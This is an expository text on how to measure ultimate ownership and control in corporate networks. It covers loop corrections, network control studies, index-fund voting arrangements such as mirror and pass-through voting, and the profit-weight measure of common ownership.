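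Even the separate figure needs a correction when there is a loop. The integrated ownership matrix gives firm B a 50 per cent stake in firm A, but firm B receives only 40 cents of each dollar that firm A pays out. The extra 10 cents come from counting money again on its second and later trips round the loop. In 1998, Baldone, Brioschi and Paleari proposed a correction that leaves out every route returning to the firm whose stake we are measuring. In this example, the correction divides 50 per cent by 1.25, firm B's diagonal entry in (I − W)⁻¹, to give 40 per cent.

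| Holder | Firm A's profits | Firm B's profits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 37.5% |
| Ben | 25% | 62.5% |
| **Total for ultimate owners** | **100%** | **100%** |
| *Passes through the other firm (do not add)* | *40%* | *50%* |

### The critical control threshold

The matrix method calculates who gets the profits, but it is a poor guide to control because it multiplies stakes. Almeida and colleagues needed a measure of control for Korean family business groups, where cross-holdings and several ownership paths to the same firm are common.

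In one example, a family owns 40 per cent of firm 1, 50 per cent of firm 2 and 5 per cent of firm 3. Firm 1 owns 30 per cent of firm 2 and 60 per cent of firm 3, and firm 2 owns 30 per cent of firm 3. The family has four routes to firm 3. The weakest links are 5 per cent on the direct route, 40 per cent through firm 1, 30 per cent through firm 2, and 30 per cent through firm 1 and then firm 2. They add up to 105 per cent because the sum counts firm 2's 30 per cent block of votes in firm 3 twice, once for each route through firm 2.

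Their alternative starts from a threshold T. The family controls a firm if its own votes there, plus the votes of all the firms it controls, come to at least T. A firm's critical control threshold is the highest T at which the family still controls it. At 40 per cent, the family controls all three firms, with 40 per cent of the votes in firm 1, 80 per cent in firm 2 and 95 per cent in firm 3. At any higher T, the family no longer controls firm 1, so firm 1's 60 per cent of the votes in firm 3 no longer count. That leaves the family with 35 per cent of firm 3, which is too little to control it. Firm 3's critical control threshold is therefore 40 per cent, while firm 2's is 50 per cent. Almeida and colleagues interpret the 40 per cent as the stake an outsider would need to challenge the family. Only 5 per cent of firm 3 is for sale directly, but an outsider who bought more than 40 per cent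 of firm 1 could contest control of both firm 1 and firm 3.

The critical control threshold is not a share of anything. The family can direct 95 per cent of the votes in firm 3 if it controls firm 1, and 35 per cent if it doesn't. Adding the products over all four routes gives it 47.6 per cent of the profits. Korean regulators use the votes a family can direct, which seems the more informative figure for most purposes, as long as the threshold for control is given with it.

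The measure solves the problem of several routes for one owner, but few other problems. For a simple chain it equals the weakest link and has the same faults. The figures for firm J's four owners still add up to 165 per cent. Loops can also allow more than one answer. In the example from Claessens and colleagues with T at 50 per cent, we can consistently say that the shareholder controls both firms, since 25 per cent plus firm B's 50 per cent is enough, or that the shareholder controls neither, since 25 per cent alone is not enough. If we begin with both firms and drop any that fail the test, as the worked examples do, the shareholder keeps both, because this method starts by assuming that the shareholder controls them.

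Almeida and colleagues also use the threshold to measure how much a family's control depends on each intermediary, by removing that firm's stakes and calculating how far the other firms' thresholds fall. Without firm 1's stakes, the threshold for firm 3 drops from 40 to 35 per cent and the one for firm 2 stays at 50, an average fall of 2.5 percentage points. In the Korean groups between 1998 and 2004, family control depended on only a few firms' stakes. These firms tended to be older and larger, and investors valued them less highly than listed group firms that had no large stakes in other members.

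### Who controls the multinationals?

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, were the first to attempt this calculation worldwide. They took 43,060 transnational corporations from the 2007 edition of the Orbis database and followed stakes up and down from each, producing a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders. They calculated each holder's "network control", meaning the revenue of the corporations it controls directly plus the revenue those corporations control in turn. They mainly assigned control by the majority rule. As a check, they also assigned it in proportion to stakes, and by a rule that gives most of the control to a shareholder much larger than the others.

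Direct cross-holdings made up only 0.44 per cent of all ownership links. But 1,318 companies formed a single core in which every member owned part of every other, directly or indirectly, and core members held about three quarters of the ownership of these companies. Loops therefore affected some of the world's largest financial firms.

Vitali and colleagues use an example of six firms, each worth 1, to show the effect of loops. Without correction, the values that the firms own or control add up to 188, and one firm accounts for 55 of that. The 1998 correction, which leaves out each firm's routes back to itself, reduces the total to about 26.

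Vitali and colleagues made a further correction for a firm outside the loop that owns a tenth of one firm inside it. The formula credits this outsider with the value of the whole network, which they call obviously wrong. The result is wrong for control, since a holder of 10 per cent can easily lose a vote, but right for profits, because the firms in the loop own all the other shares and any profits they pay out eventually reach the outsider. The correction cuts the outsider's value from 6 to 1.5, which is its own value of 1 plus a tenth of the value assigned to the firm it partly owns.

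Even after both corrections, the six values add up to about 21, more than three times the true total. Most of the excess comes from the other kind of double counting, in which the method credits a firm's value to the firm itself, to its owner, and to the owner's owner.

The headline result is that 737 holders, or 0.6 per cent of all the corporations and shareholders in the ranking, had 80 per cent of the network control. Within that group, 147 corporations in the core had 38 per cent of the total, and about three quarters of them were financial firms. The total counts many companies several times, so these percentages do not mean that 737 holders controlled 80 per cent of the revenue. Some of the holders were clearly intermediaries, such as the Depository Trust Company, which ranked 39th and keeps shares in safe custody for other financial firms. Governments and individual people appeared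 mainly further down the ranking.

Vitali and colleagues described the core as an economic "super-entity", but said that no study had shown, or ruled out, that it ever acted as a bloc. Some later accounts are less precise. *Corporate power and global value chains*, a review of research on multinationals, describes the 737 as a core of corporations, although only 298 of them were transnational corporations and only 147 of those were in the core.

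Mizuno and colleagues argue that network control overstates control in some cases and understates it in others. Suppose a person has a majority of a holding company, which has a majority of a shipping line. Network control credits the shipping line to both the person and the holding company, so it is counted twice. Now suppose the holding company has only 25 per cent of the shipping line and the person has another 30 per cent directly. The person can direct 55 per cent of the votes, but the majority version of network control credits the person with no control of the shipping line, because neither block is a majority alone.

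When Mizuno and colleagues calculated network control for 2016, State Street ranked 485th and Vanguard 96,635th. The two asset managers had been fifth and eighth in the 2007 ranking. One would expect low ranks under a majority rule, since the big asset managers rarely hold more than 10 per cent of a large American company. Their high ranks in 2007 are harder to explain. The two teams used different samples, but a difference this large suggests that they also applied the rule differently, so I would not rely on either ranking for a particular firm's position.

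One way to avoid double counting is to measure the control of a group rather than of each member. Glattfelder and Battiston ranked the shareholders in each of 48 national stock markets and added them to a group one at a time, from the most important down. A company's value counts once, as soon as the group's combined direct stake passes 50 per cent, so the total can never exceed the value of the market. They found that companies in English-speaking countries typically have many shareholders, but that a very small group of holders can together outvote everyone else across much of the market. In continental Europe, they found that companies typically have few shareholders, but that control of the market is spread among more holders. The same method could show how much of a market people could control together without the votes of any fund or company.

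### Separate figures for owners and intermediaries

Mizuno and colleagues designed their Network Power Index so that its figures add up. It extends the Shapley-Shubik index to whole ownership networks. An owner's index for a company is the chance that the owner ends up controlling it, directly or through other companies.

In a version of their example, Bea owns 40 per cent of a company, Carl owns 30 per cent and a holding company owns 30 per cent. Carl and Eva each own half of the holding company, so each has an even chance of controlling it. If Carl controls it, he directs 60 per cent of the votes in the company below and is certain to win. If Eva controls it, no one has a majority and any two of the three shareholders can win together, so each has a one-in-three chance. Carl's index is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓, or two thirds. Bea and Eva have a sixth each.

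| Holder | Share of profits | Weakest links added | Network Power Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 40% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Carl | 45% | 60% | 66.7% |
| Eva | 15% | 30% | 16.7% |
| **Total for ultimate owners** | **100%** | **130%** | **100%** |
| *Passes through the holding company (do not add)* | *30%* | – | *41.7%* |

The figure of 41.7 per cent comes from Network Power Flow, a later measure that Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki created for intermediaries in *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (2023). It measures how often control runs through a particular holder. When Carl controls the holding company, its votes and his own are equally likely to complete the majority, which contributes ½ × ½. When Eva controls it, its votes complete the majority a third of the time, which contributes ½ × ⅓. For a whole network, the measure adds up these chances over the intermediary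 and all the companies below it, weighting each by its sales.

Mizuno and colleagues used simulation because exact calculation is impossible for millions of companies. Every company starts out labelled with its own name. In each round, the program picks each company's shareholders in random order until those picked hold a majority, then copies the label of the last one picked onto the company. In the next round, shareholders with the same label vote as one. After thousands of rounds, the fraction of rounds in which a company carried an owner's label estimates that owner's index. A label could circulate forever in a loop, so the program occasionally resets a company's label to its own name.

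On 2016 data, this changed the ranking of the world's most powerful shareholders. BlackRock ranked first and Vanguard second by direct stakes alone, but they ranked 31,340th and 360,167th on the Network Power Index because they have owners of their own. The Chinese government rose from 272nd to first.

The 2023 study compared both measures for December 2020. The amounts are the companies' sales, in trillions of dollars, weighted by the chance of control.

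| Holder | Power as ultimate owner | Control passing through | Most powerful owner, and its chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of China | 17.03 | 16.75 | None |
| SASAC, its agency for state companies | 0 | 11.91 | Government of China, 100% |
| BlackRock | 0.00 | 7.87 | Government of Kuwait, 14% |
| Vanguard Group | 0.00 | 7.73 | Vanguard Index Funds, 21% |
| State Street | 0.00 | 3.62 | Johnson family, 8% |
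| Government of Norway | 2.57 | 2.74 | None |

Adding the Chinese government's 16.75 trillion to SASAC's 11.91 trillion would count many of the same companies twice. SASAC and BlackRock are both intermediaries with almost no power as ultimate owners, but one owner directs everything SASAC does, while BlackRock's owners are so scattered that none is likely to control it. Mizuno and colleagues conclude that BlackRock can use its power independently.

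This is the most important result from the network studies for human influence, but it also reveals a gap in them. In these data, BlackRock's owners are the people and institutions that hold its shares. The savers whose money it invests are its customers, so they do not appear above it in the network. If a teacher's pension is in a BlackRock fund, tracing ownership upwards from the companies the fund invests in would not lead to her.

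Some of the "ultimate owners" are neither people nor states. Vanguard Index Funds, which ranked sixth in 2016, holds shares for others, as do two more holders in the top twenty, HSBC Custody Nominees in Australia and one of Vanguard's bond funds. They count as ultimate owners because the database lists no owner above them. In a study of human influence, they belong with the unknown owners, or with savers as a group if it is clear who those savers are.

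The amounts are less precise than their two decimal places imply. To stop loops from inflating Network Power Flow, the program reduces it by 15 per cent at each link, then divides all the results by 0.59 so that they match the Network Power Index on average. A holder at the top of unusually long chains will therefore tend to score too low. Loops still cause problems, as with the French banking group BPCE, which is partly owned by its own subsidiaries. It scored 2.50 trillion for control passing through it but only 0.39 trillion as an ultimate owner. Mizuno and colleagues also assumed that shareholders missing from the data voted with the company's management. Most of the missing stakes are below 1 per cent, the range where ordinary investors' stakes would fall.

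### Which measure suits which holder

In their 2026 review, Abeltino and colleagues rate the main measures on how well they identify ultimate owners and how well they capture the power of intermediaries.

| Measure | Ultimate owners | Intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Voting power index for a single company | Fair | Poor |
| Network control (Vitali and colleagues), with or without the loop correction | Good | Fair |
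| PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, applied to shareholdings | Fair | Good |
| Cheapest set of share purchases that would give control | Good | Good |
| Network Power Index | Excellent | Fair |
| Network Power Flow | Good | Excellent |

The ratings are the reviewers' judgement of the theory and the published evidence, not the results of a test on common data. They still support keeping two figures, since no measure is rated excellent for both kinds of holder. I would rate network control lower for ultimate owners because its corrected values overshoot so far in the six-firm example. Abeltino and colleagues also criticise it, but because a fixed threshold ignores minority shareholders who may be decisive.

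Like the critical control threshold, the purchase models calculate what an outsider would have to buy, and loops can distort their results in the same way. Abeltino and colleagues explain that the original model lets companies in a circle support each other's control, so a small purchase appears enough to take over the whole group. A later version rules this out.

Abeltino and colleagues suggest replacing the Shapley-Shubik index in Network Power Flow with one that Ronald Johnston proposed in 1978. Johnston's index divides the credit for a win equally among all the members without whom the group would lose. They expect this to work better where companies own a lot of each other's shares, because crediting only the last voter needed to win may exaggerate the power of ultimate owners and hide the power of intermediaries.

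## Pension funds and index funds: who casts the vote

To include a saver such as the teacher in the map of owners, a researcher has to trace the money and the votes separately, because both pass from the company to the index fund but then go to different parties.

### Where money and votes part

Suppose an index fund owns 5 per cent of a listed company. The teacher's pension fund supplied 2 per cent of the index fund's money, and her savings are one hundred-thousandth of the pension fund. Multiplying the three gives her one hundred-millionth of the company's profits. If the company earns $10 billion a year, her part is $100 before fees and taxes. (Some schemes promise a pension based on salary, in which case the $100 helps to back the promise and doesn't raise her pension.)

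| Step | Money | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Company to index fund | 5% of profits | 5% of votes |
| Index fund to asset manager | A small yearly fee | All the fund's votes |
| Index fund to pension fund | 2% of what is left | Usually none |
| Pension fund to teacher | About $100 a year | None |

The pension fund's trustees choose the index fund and can take the money out, but choosing a fund does not entitle them to tell the manager how to vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American fund managers, set out the legal position on 1 December 2026 in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. Under this guidance, the manager's client is the index fund itself, and the fund's board decides how much voting authority the manager has. A large pension fund can avoid this by hiring a manager to run a separate account.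 The pension fund is then the client and can keep the votes, but only if the contract says so. If the contract gives the manager general discretion and doesn't mention voting, the SEC treats the manager as having the votes.

American fund managers now vote nearly every share they can. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces the habit to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor said that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. The SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers in 2003. Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, says that firms gradually turned this duty into a promise to vote on everything. Many bought voting recommendations from proxy advisers, the largest of which are ISS and Glass Lewis.

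The people whose money is invested in shares now commonly do not control the votes. *Mass Corporate Governance* (Griffin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that institutional investors control the votes of about 71 per cent of publicly traded shares.

### The votes of the three largest managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run most of the big American index funds, and estimates of their combined stake vary. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026), in *Mirror Voting*, put it at more than 25 per cent of the shares of most S&P 500 companies, relying on a 2019 article by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst. Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, gives roughly 20 per cent of the whole American stock market. *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) gives the lowest figure, 15 to 16 per cent of the S&P 500, but adds that this figure understates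 the managers' voting influence.

Part of the difference may arise because some figures count shares and others count votes. Individual investors hold about 16 per cent of a large company's shares and vote only about a third of them, according to research that Hu and colleagues use. That leaves about 11 per cent of the votes uncast, so managers with 22 per cent of the shares would cast nearly 25 per cent of the votes. A quarter of the votes is a reasonable estimate for a large American company, but a study of one company should take the stakes from its own filings.

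Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) explains that BlackRock and Vanguard have each divided their voting between two teams. The split has changed little so far, because one of BlackRock's teams covers about 90 per cent of the firm's assets and Vanguard's two teams have identical policies for American companies. Until the voting records of Vanguard's teams diverge, it makes sense to treat them as one voter when calculating a voting power index.

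### Powerful, passive or both

In 2018 the law professor John Coates predicted that control of most public companies would soon be "concentrated in the hands of a dozen or fewer people". He called this a problem of legitimacy and accountability, because few savers know who these people are or what they think. According to Hu and colleagues, about a dozen professionals at the three managers now vote the shares of America's largest companies on behalf of millions of savers.

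Bebchuk and Hirst agree that the managers hold a great deal of power, but expect them to use too little of it because their fees give them little reason to use more. Suppose a fund that charges 0.04 per cent a year holds $1 billion of a company's shares, and careful work by the manager raises their value by 1 per cent. Savers gain $10 million, while the manager gains $4,000 a year in fees. Like the controller of a very tall pyramid, the manager casts all the votes on the fund's shares but receives almost none of the profits. Rival funds that hold the same company also gain, without paying for any of the work.

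The managers' budgets fit this account. Bebchuk and Hirst estimate that BlackRock spent less than four working days and $5,000 a year overseeing a company in which it had invested $1 billion, and that the other two managers spent about half as much. Together, the three spent less than 0.2 per cent of their fee income on such work.

There is also plenty of evidence that index funds defer to company boards. Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020) reported on a series of Harvard Law School papers that found a hands-off approach. According to Goswami, Vanguard supported 8.6 per cent of dissident shareholders' candidates for company boards in 2025, State Street 11 per cent and BlackRock 14 per cent. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) notes that Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social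 proposals it considered at American companies.

A high rate of support for boards proves little by itself, because most ballot items are routine. Across all shareholders, average support for management's own resolutions was 95.6 per cent in 2025, according to *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Comparing asset managers is more informative, and the same review found that the ten largest American managers sided with company management more often than the next 40 did. The three also do not vote as a bloc. State Street opposed 10.7 per cent of directors in 2025, while Vanguard opposed fewer than 5 per cent, according to *Divergent Mandates* (2026).

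Voting records cannot settle how much power the managers have, because a board that expects opposition may change its plans before the vote, sometimes after learning in a private meeting what a manager wants. Vanguard held discussions with 1,336 companies in the year its report covers, about a tenth of those where it voted. The influence may lie with a few people at the managers, as Coates worries, or with company boards, if the managers really do defer to them, but the teacher has none in either case.

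### Four ways to handle the votes

The SEC's December guidance confirms that a manager and an index fund may agree on almost any voting arrangement. The manager can vote on everything, on certain matters only, or not at all. It can also agree only to "abstain", which means returning a ballot that takes no side. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, notes that the guidance also covers mirror voting, where the manager copies the proportions in which other shareholders voted, and pass-through voting, where savers state their preferences or pick a policy. The guidance doesn't require any of these arrangements, but it calls for full disclosure and the client's informed consent. The client is the fund, so its board can consent without asking savers.

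| Arrangement | Who decides the fund's votes | What a saver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manager votes | Manager's staff, under a policy adopted by the fund's board | Move her money, if her scheme lets her |
| Savers pick a policy | Whoever writes and applies the policy | Pick a policy and change it later |
| Manager mirrors | The other shareholders who vote | Nothing through the fund |
| Nobody votes | Nobody, so other votes count for more | Nothing through the fund |

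The INDEX Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress, would go further. According to Hu and colleagues, it would require the largest fund families to follow the voting instructions of savers who send them and to mirror other shareholders' votes with the remaining shares.

### What happens when index funds stop voting

If index funds hold 25 of a company's 100 shares and don't vote, but all the other shareholders do, only 75 votes are cast. A shareholder with 1 per cent of the shares then casts 1/75 of the votes, or 1.33 per cent.

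Mirror voting gives that shareholder the same weight. Suppose the other shareholders cast 45 votes for a proposal and 30 against, which is 60 per cent in favour. Funds that mirror them add 15 votes for and 10 against, so the total is 60 to 40, still 60 per cent in favour. Mirroring preserves any other split in the same way, because the funds' votes divide in the same proportion as the rest. The 1 per cent holder casts one vote and shifts another third of a vote (25/75) at the funds, for a total of 1.33 votes out of 100.

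This extra weight goes to every other shareholder in proportion to their votes, so the largest shareholders gain the most. A founder with 40 of the 100 shares can lose if everyone else unites against them. If the funds stop voting or mirror the other shareholders' votes, the founder controls 40/75, or 53 per cent, of the vote and cannot lose an ordinary vote. The stake that guarantees control falls from just over 50 per cent of the shares to just over 37.5 per cent. Dorothy Lund, a law professor who has argued that index funds should not vote, sees the shift as an advantage because it favours shareholders who chose the company and have a reason to study it. It would also favour founders and parent companies whose interests differ from those of savers.

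Mirroring and not voting give different results when the law counts something other than votes for and against. The clearest case is a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be present before a meeting can do business. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, sets it at half the shares unless a company's bylaws set a lower figure, which can't be less than a third. Suppose the owners of only 40 of the other 75 shares vote. A company with the standard quorum can't hold its meeting if the funds stay away, but it can if they mirror, because 65 shares are then present.

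The majority required matters too. Mergers and changes to a company's charter usually need a majority of all shares, including those whose owners did nothing. Some other decisions need a majority of the shares present, so that an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. With 45 votes for and 30 against from the other shareholders, the results are:

| Majority required | Funds absent | Funds abstain | Funds mirror |
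|---|---|---|---|
| Of votes for and against | 60%, passes | 60%, passes | 60%, passes |
| Of shares present | 60%, passes | 45%, fails | 60%, passes |
| Of all shares | 45%, fails | 45%, fails | 60%, passes |

One option in the SEC's guidance is for a manager to always abstain, which the SEC says could help companies reach a quorum. But under the second kind of majority, shown in the middle column, abstaining counts against every proposal, even though the manager has supposedly left the decision to others.

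It is less obvious which column is neutral. *Mirroring the Market* (Atkinson and Macey, 2026) proposes judging neutrality by the result the other shareholders would have reached if they had been the company's only shareholders. In the merger example, 45 of their 75 shares are in favour, so the merger should pass. Mirroring produces that result here, but staying away does not.

Mirroring fails the standard when turnout is low. Suppose the owners of the 75 shares cast 35 votes for a merger and five against, and don't vote the other 35. Only 47 per cent of the 75 shares back the merger, so it should fail. But 87.5 per cent of the votes cast are in favour, so funds that copy them add about 22 votes for the merger, and it passes with 57 of the 100 shares. In Atkinson and Macey's most extreme example, index funds hold half of a company and only one other share is voted. If that vote is in favour,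 the funds copy it and the proposal passes with 51 per cent of all shares.

They recommend that funds count silence as well. In the merger example, the funds would cast 35/75 of their shares in favour, leaving support at 47 per cent. If the other shareholders don't form a quorum on their own, the funds would stay away from the vote.

### How often mirroring would change a result

Hu and colleagues recalculated American shareholder votes from 2005 to 2025 to see what would have changed if index funds had mirrored other shareholders' votes. The June version of their paper reported that only 12 of 644,954 results would have changed, but the low number was mostly due to an assumption. The vote totals didn't show how index funds had voted, so the researchers assumed that the funds' votes split in the same proportions as everyone's. Under that assumption, the funds were already voting like other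 shareholders, so making them copy those shareholders could change almost nothing.

One of their own examples shows how the assumption can miss a changed result. A director wins by 5.5 million votes to 4.5 million. Index funds cast 3 million of those votes, 90 per cent of them in favour, while the other shareholders cast 2.8 million votes in favour and 4.2 million against. If the index funds had mirrored the other shareholders, the director would have lost. The calculation would have missed this because it would have treated the index funds' votes as only 55 per cent in favour.

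Hu and colleagues are more cautious in the revised abstract, where they say that mirroring would have changed fewer than half a per cent of results, and possibly far fewer, depending on the method. In a sample of the same size, half a per cent is about 3,200 results, more than 250 times the original figure. They still find mirroring the least disruptive of the rules they compare, and find that making index funds follow management or a proxy adviser would have had significant effects, particularly on contentious items. Their quorum estimate has also changed. In June they found that about one meeting in ten would have lacked a quorum if index funds had not taken part. The SEC's guidance cites about 3 per cent, from a September version.

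Even the higher limit for mirroring looks small, but it is a rate across all shareholder votes, most of which are so lopsided that they would come out the same under almost any rule. It is a poor guide to the few votes close enough for anyone's influence to matter. The method also assumes that other shareholders would have voted as they did, but Lund and Talley (2026) argue in *House of Mirrors* that mirroring can alter strategic behaviour. One reason is that mirroring gives an investor who wants to influence a company a third more votes for each share they buy.

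### Letting savers pick a policy

Voting choice is the only one of the four arrangements that gives savers a say through the fund. BlackRock began offering it to institutional clients in 2022 and has since extended it to some individual investors. Hu and colleagues report that clients with roughly a quarter of the eligible institutional assets have enrolled, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the individual accounts that BlackRock invited. Pension trustees have advisers and a legal duty to their members, which may explain why they take part more often. But if the teacher's trustees enrol, they choose the voting policy, and her influence on it depends on how they run the scheme.

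Vanguard's programme, Investor Choice, is aimed more at individuals. Vanguard (2026) reported on 29 September that participation had grown in a year from 82,000 investors with $9 billion in assets to 507,000 with $151 billion. The programme now covers about $4 trillion in assets.

The proportion taking part has hardly changed, though. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page lists nearly 22 million eligible investors, so about 2.3 per cent participate. By assets, participation is about 3.8 per cent, compared with about 3.4 per cent a year earlier, when Vanguard (2025) reported nearly $9 billion out of $264 billion. Most of the growth therefore came from opening the programme to more funds. Almazora cites a survey of 914 investors for Vanguard in which 55 per cent expressed strong interest in such programmes, a much larger share than takes part. Vanguard plans to include all its American share index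 funds in 2027, and investors have already picked policies for another $120 billion in those funds.

The participating assets were divided among the policies as follows:

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones, focused on shareholder wealth | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis, focused on environmental, social and governance issues (ESG) | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
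| Mirror other shareholders | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Don't vote | 2% | 2% | – | – |

Different people and funds took part each year, so the fall in support for the ESG policy doesn't show that savers changed their minds. The figures also weight each choice by the amount invested. The average participant had about $110,000 in the programme in 2025 and nearly $300,000 in 2026, perhaps because large retirement plans joined. Nearly 80 employers and other plan sponsors now choose a policy on behalf of their savers, who Vanguard says number over a million. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38 per cent of those under 30 selected the ESG policy, compared with 16 per cent of those aged 62 to 80.

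The fund votes according to its own policy for any investor who doesn't choose another. This default covers more than 96 per cent of the eligible money, so it matters far more than any other option.

Even a programme that faithfully applies investors' choices is inexact. Index funds often lend out shares for a fee, and Vanguard excludes those shares from the total it divides among investors. For investors who pick mirroring, Vanguard copies the votes that one processing company had received by the day before the meeting, and these may differ from the final result.

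### Does picking from a menu count as influence?

A saver's choice of policy can change how her share is voted only when that policy differs from the fund's own. Vanguard backs more than 95 per cent of directors, so switching to the board-aligned policy will rarely change her vote in a director election. The ESG policy makes more difference, since Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals, and under that policy her share would have been voted for every one that Glass Lewis recommended.

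So far the combined effect is tiny. The ESG policy covers 12 per cent of the participating assets, or about $18 billion of the eligible $4 trillion (0.45 per cent). If the eligible funds hold 8 per cent of a company and participation is the same in each fund, the ESG policy determines how 0.036 per cent of the company's votes are cast. The effect could be much larger if everyone used the programme, though it would not necessarily favour dissenters. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Alon Brav and colleagues, which found that applying the programme to all of Vanguard's indexed assets in 2024 would have defeated two shareholder proposals that passed. Participants mostly preferred policies that favour management.

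Savers who choose a voting policy from a menu, understand the choice and can reverse it have real influence over who decides on mergers and directors. They don't make those decisions themselves, just as people who elect a parliament don't vote on its laws. A researcher could record the votes under the organization that applies the policy, such as Glass Lewis, and note that a group of savers can take those votes away.

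The board-aligned policy lets a company's directors determine votes in their own election. Like a subsidiary voting shares in its parent, this strengthens whoever already runs the company. ExxonMobil offers its individual shareholders a similar standing instruction. A saver who trusts the board may want this, and she can still change her mind, but anyone measuring control should credit her votes to the board while the instruction lasts.

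The menus of voting policies are a more serious limit. The Ash Center's *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Investor Preferences* describes a study by Pablo Montagnes, Zachary Peskowitz and Suhas Sridharan of whether the policies match what investors want. According to Hu and colleagues, the study found that the policies incompletely represent both progressive and conservative investors. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (2025) notes that none of the large index managers offers a policy aimed at reducing the costs that companies impose on everyone else, so a saver who wants one can only pick the closest substitute.

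More participation might not solve the problem either. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) models investors who can delegate their votes to the fund or keep them. According to Hu and colleagues, the model shows that investors' choices can be inefficient even if taking part requires no effort or expense, so apathy is not the whole explanation.

A voting policy also can't help with a question that never reaches the ballot. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). In September the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that governs when companies must include such proposals in their voting papers. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) would leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents. If those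 keep most proposals out, savers who picked the ESG policy will have few chances to vote differently from the fund.

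## One investor across competing companies

An index fund that also owns a company's rivals may affect how the company behaves, even on questions shareholders never vote on. An airline that cuts its fares takes passengers from other airlines. A shareholder who owns only that airline may gain, but one who owns all of them probably loses, because much of the new business comes from her other holdings and every passenger pays less. Managers who want to please their shareholders may therefore compete less hard when those shareholders also own the rivals. Economists call this pattern of holdings common ownership.

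A map of one company's owners cannot show whether they also own shares in its competitors. Suppose a fund owns 10 per cent of company A. If it also owns 10 per cent of a rival, company B, it gives A's managers a reason to care about B's profits, but A's share register looks the same as it would if the fund owned none of B.

### The weight on a rival's profit

The standard formula comes from Salop and O'Brien's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), which extended the analysis of mergers to investors who own only part of a company. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020) explain that inferring a company's aims from overlapping holdings requires two further assumptions: that each investor wants the highest total profit from everything she holds, and that managers maximise a weighted sum of their investors' profits, with more weight for investors who have more control.

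Let π(A) and π(B) be the two companies' profits. For each investor *i*, let β(i,A) and β(i,B) be her shares of those profits, and let γ(i,A) be the weight that A's managers give her. Her income from the two companies is β(i,A)π(A) + β(i,B)π(B). A's managers multiply each investor's income by her γ and add up the results. Dividing the sum by the total number multiplying π(A), which doesn't change the best decision, leaves them maximising

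π(A) + κ × π(B)

where

κ = Σ γ(i,A) β(i,B) / Σ γ(i,A) β(i,A)

and Σ means adding up over all of A's shareholders. The number κ (the Greek letter kappa) is called the profit weight. It is the amount of A's own profit that the managers would give up for one more dollar of profit at B. If κ is 0, they ignore B, and if it is 1, they act as though the companies had merged. With several rivals, each has its own κ.

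Suppose a fund holds 10 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B. Each company has one other 10 per cent holder, who owns none of the rival, and small investors hold the remaining 80 per cent. If control is proportional to stakes, so that γ equals β, the calculation for A is:

| Shareholder in A | Control weight × share of B | Control weight × share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
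| Other large holder | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Small investors | About 0 | About 0 |
| **Total** | **0.01** | **0.02** |

Dividing 0.01 by 0.02 gives a κ of 0.5, so A's managers give B's profit half the weight they give A's. The same calculation for B also gives 0.5. The small investors barely affect the result because the formula multiplies each one's tiny stake by an equally tiny control weight. If 80,000 of them hold 0.001 per cent each, together they add only 0.000008 to the second column.

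Suppose cutting A's prices would raise its profit by $10 million and reduce B's by $24 million. Managers who cared only about A would do it. With a κ of 0.5, A's managers count B's loss as $12 million, so they leave prices alone. The fund avoids a loss of $1.4 million, and the other large holder misses a gain of $1 million. The small investors, who own most of A, miss a gain of $8 million.

A textbook model shows how this could affect prices. Two identical companies each choose how much to produce, at a cost of $100 a unit, and sales fall in a straight line to zero as the price rises to $400. The price exceeds cost by $300 × (1 + κ)/(3 + κ). The price is therefore $200 with no common ownership, about $229 when κ is 0.5, and $250, the monopoly price, when κ is 1.

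### What the weight assumes about control

The profit weight depends on how stakes turn into control, and the rules for tracing ownership through a chain differ on the same point. In the example, any method that treats equal stakes equally gives 0.5. The methods give different results if the other large holder in A has 20 per cent and the fund still has 10 per cent.

| Assumption about control of A | κ if the other holder has 10% | κ if the other holder has 20% |
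|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stakes | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Equal for the two large holders | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fund has no control | 0 | 0 |
| Fund has all the control | 1 | 1 |

Both indices treat the small investors as an ocean. Under the Banzhaf index, the 20 per cent holder then always decides the vote, so the fund's stake in B is irrelevant. Someone who believes index funds defer completely to boards might choose the row where the fund has no control, although the formula then gives control to the other shareholders rather than the board.

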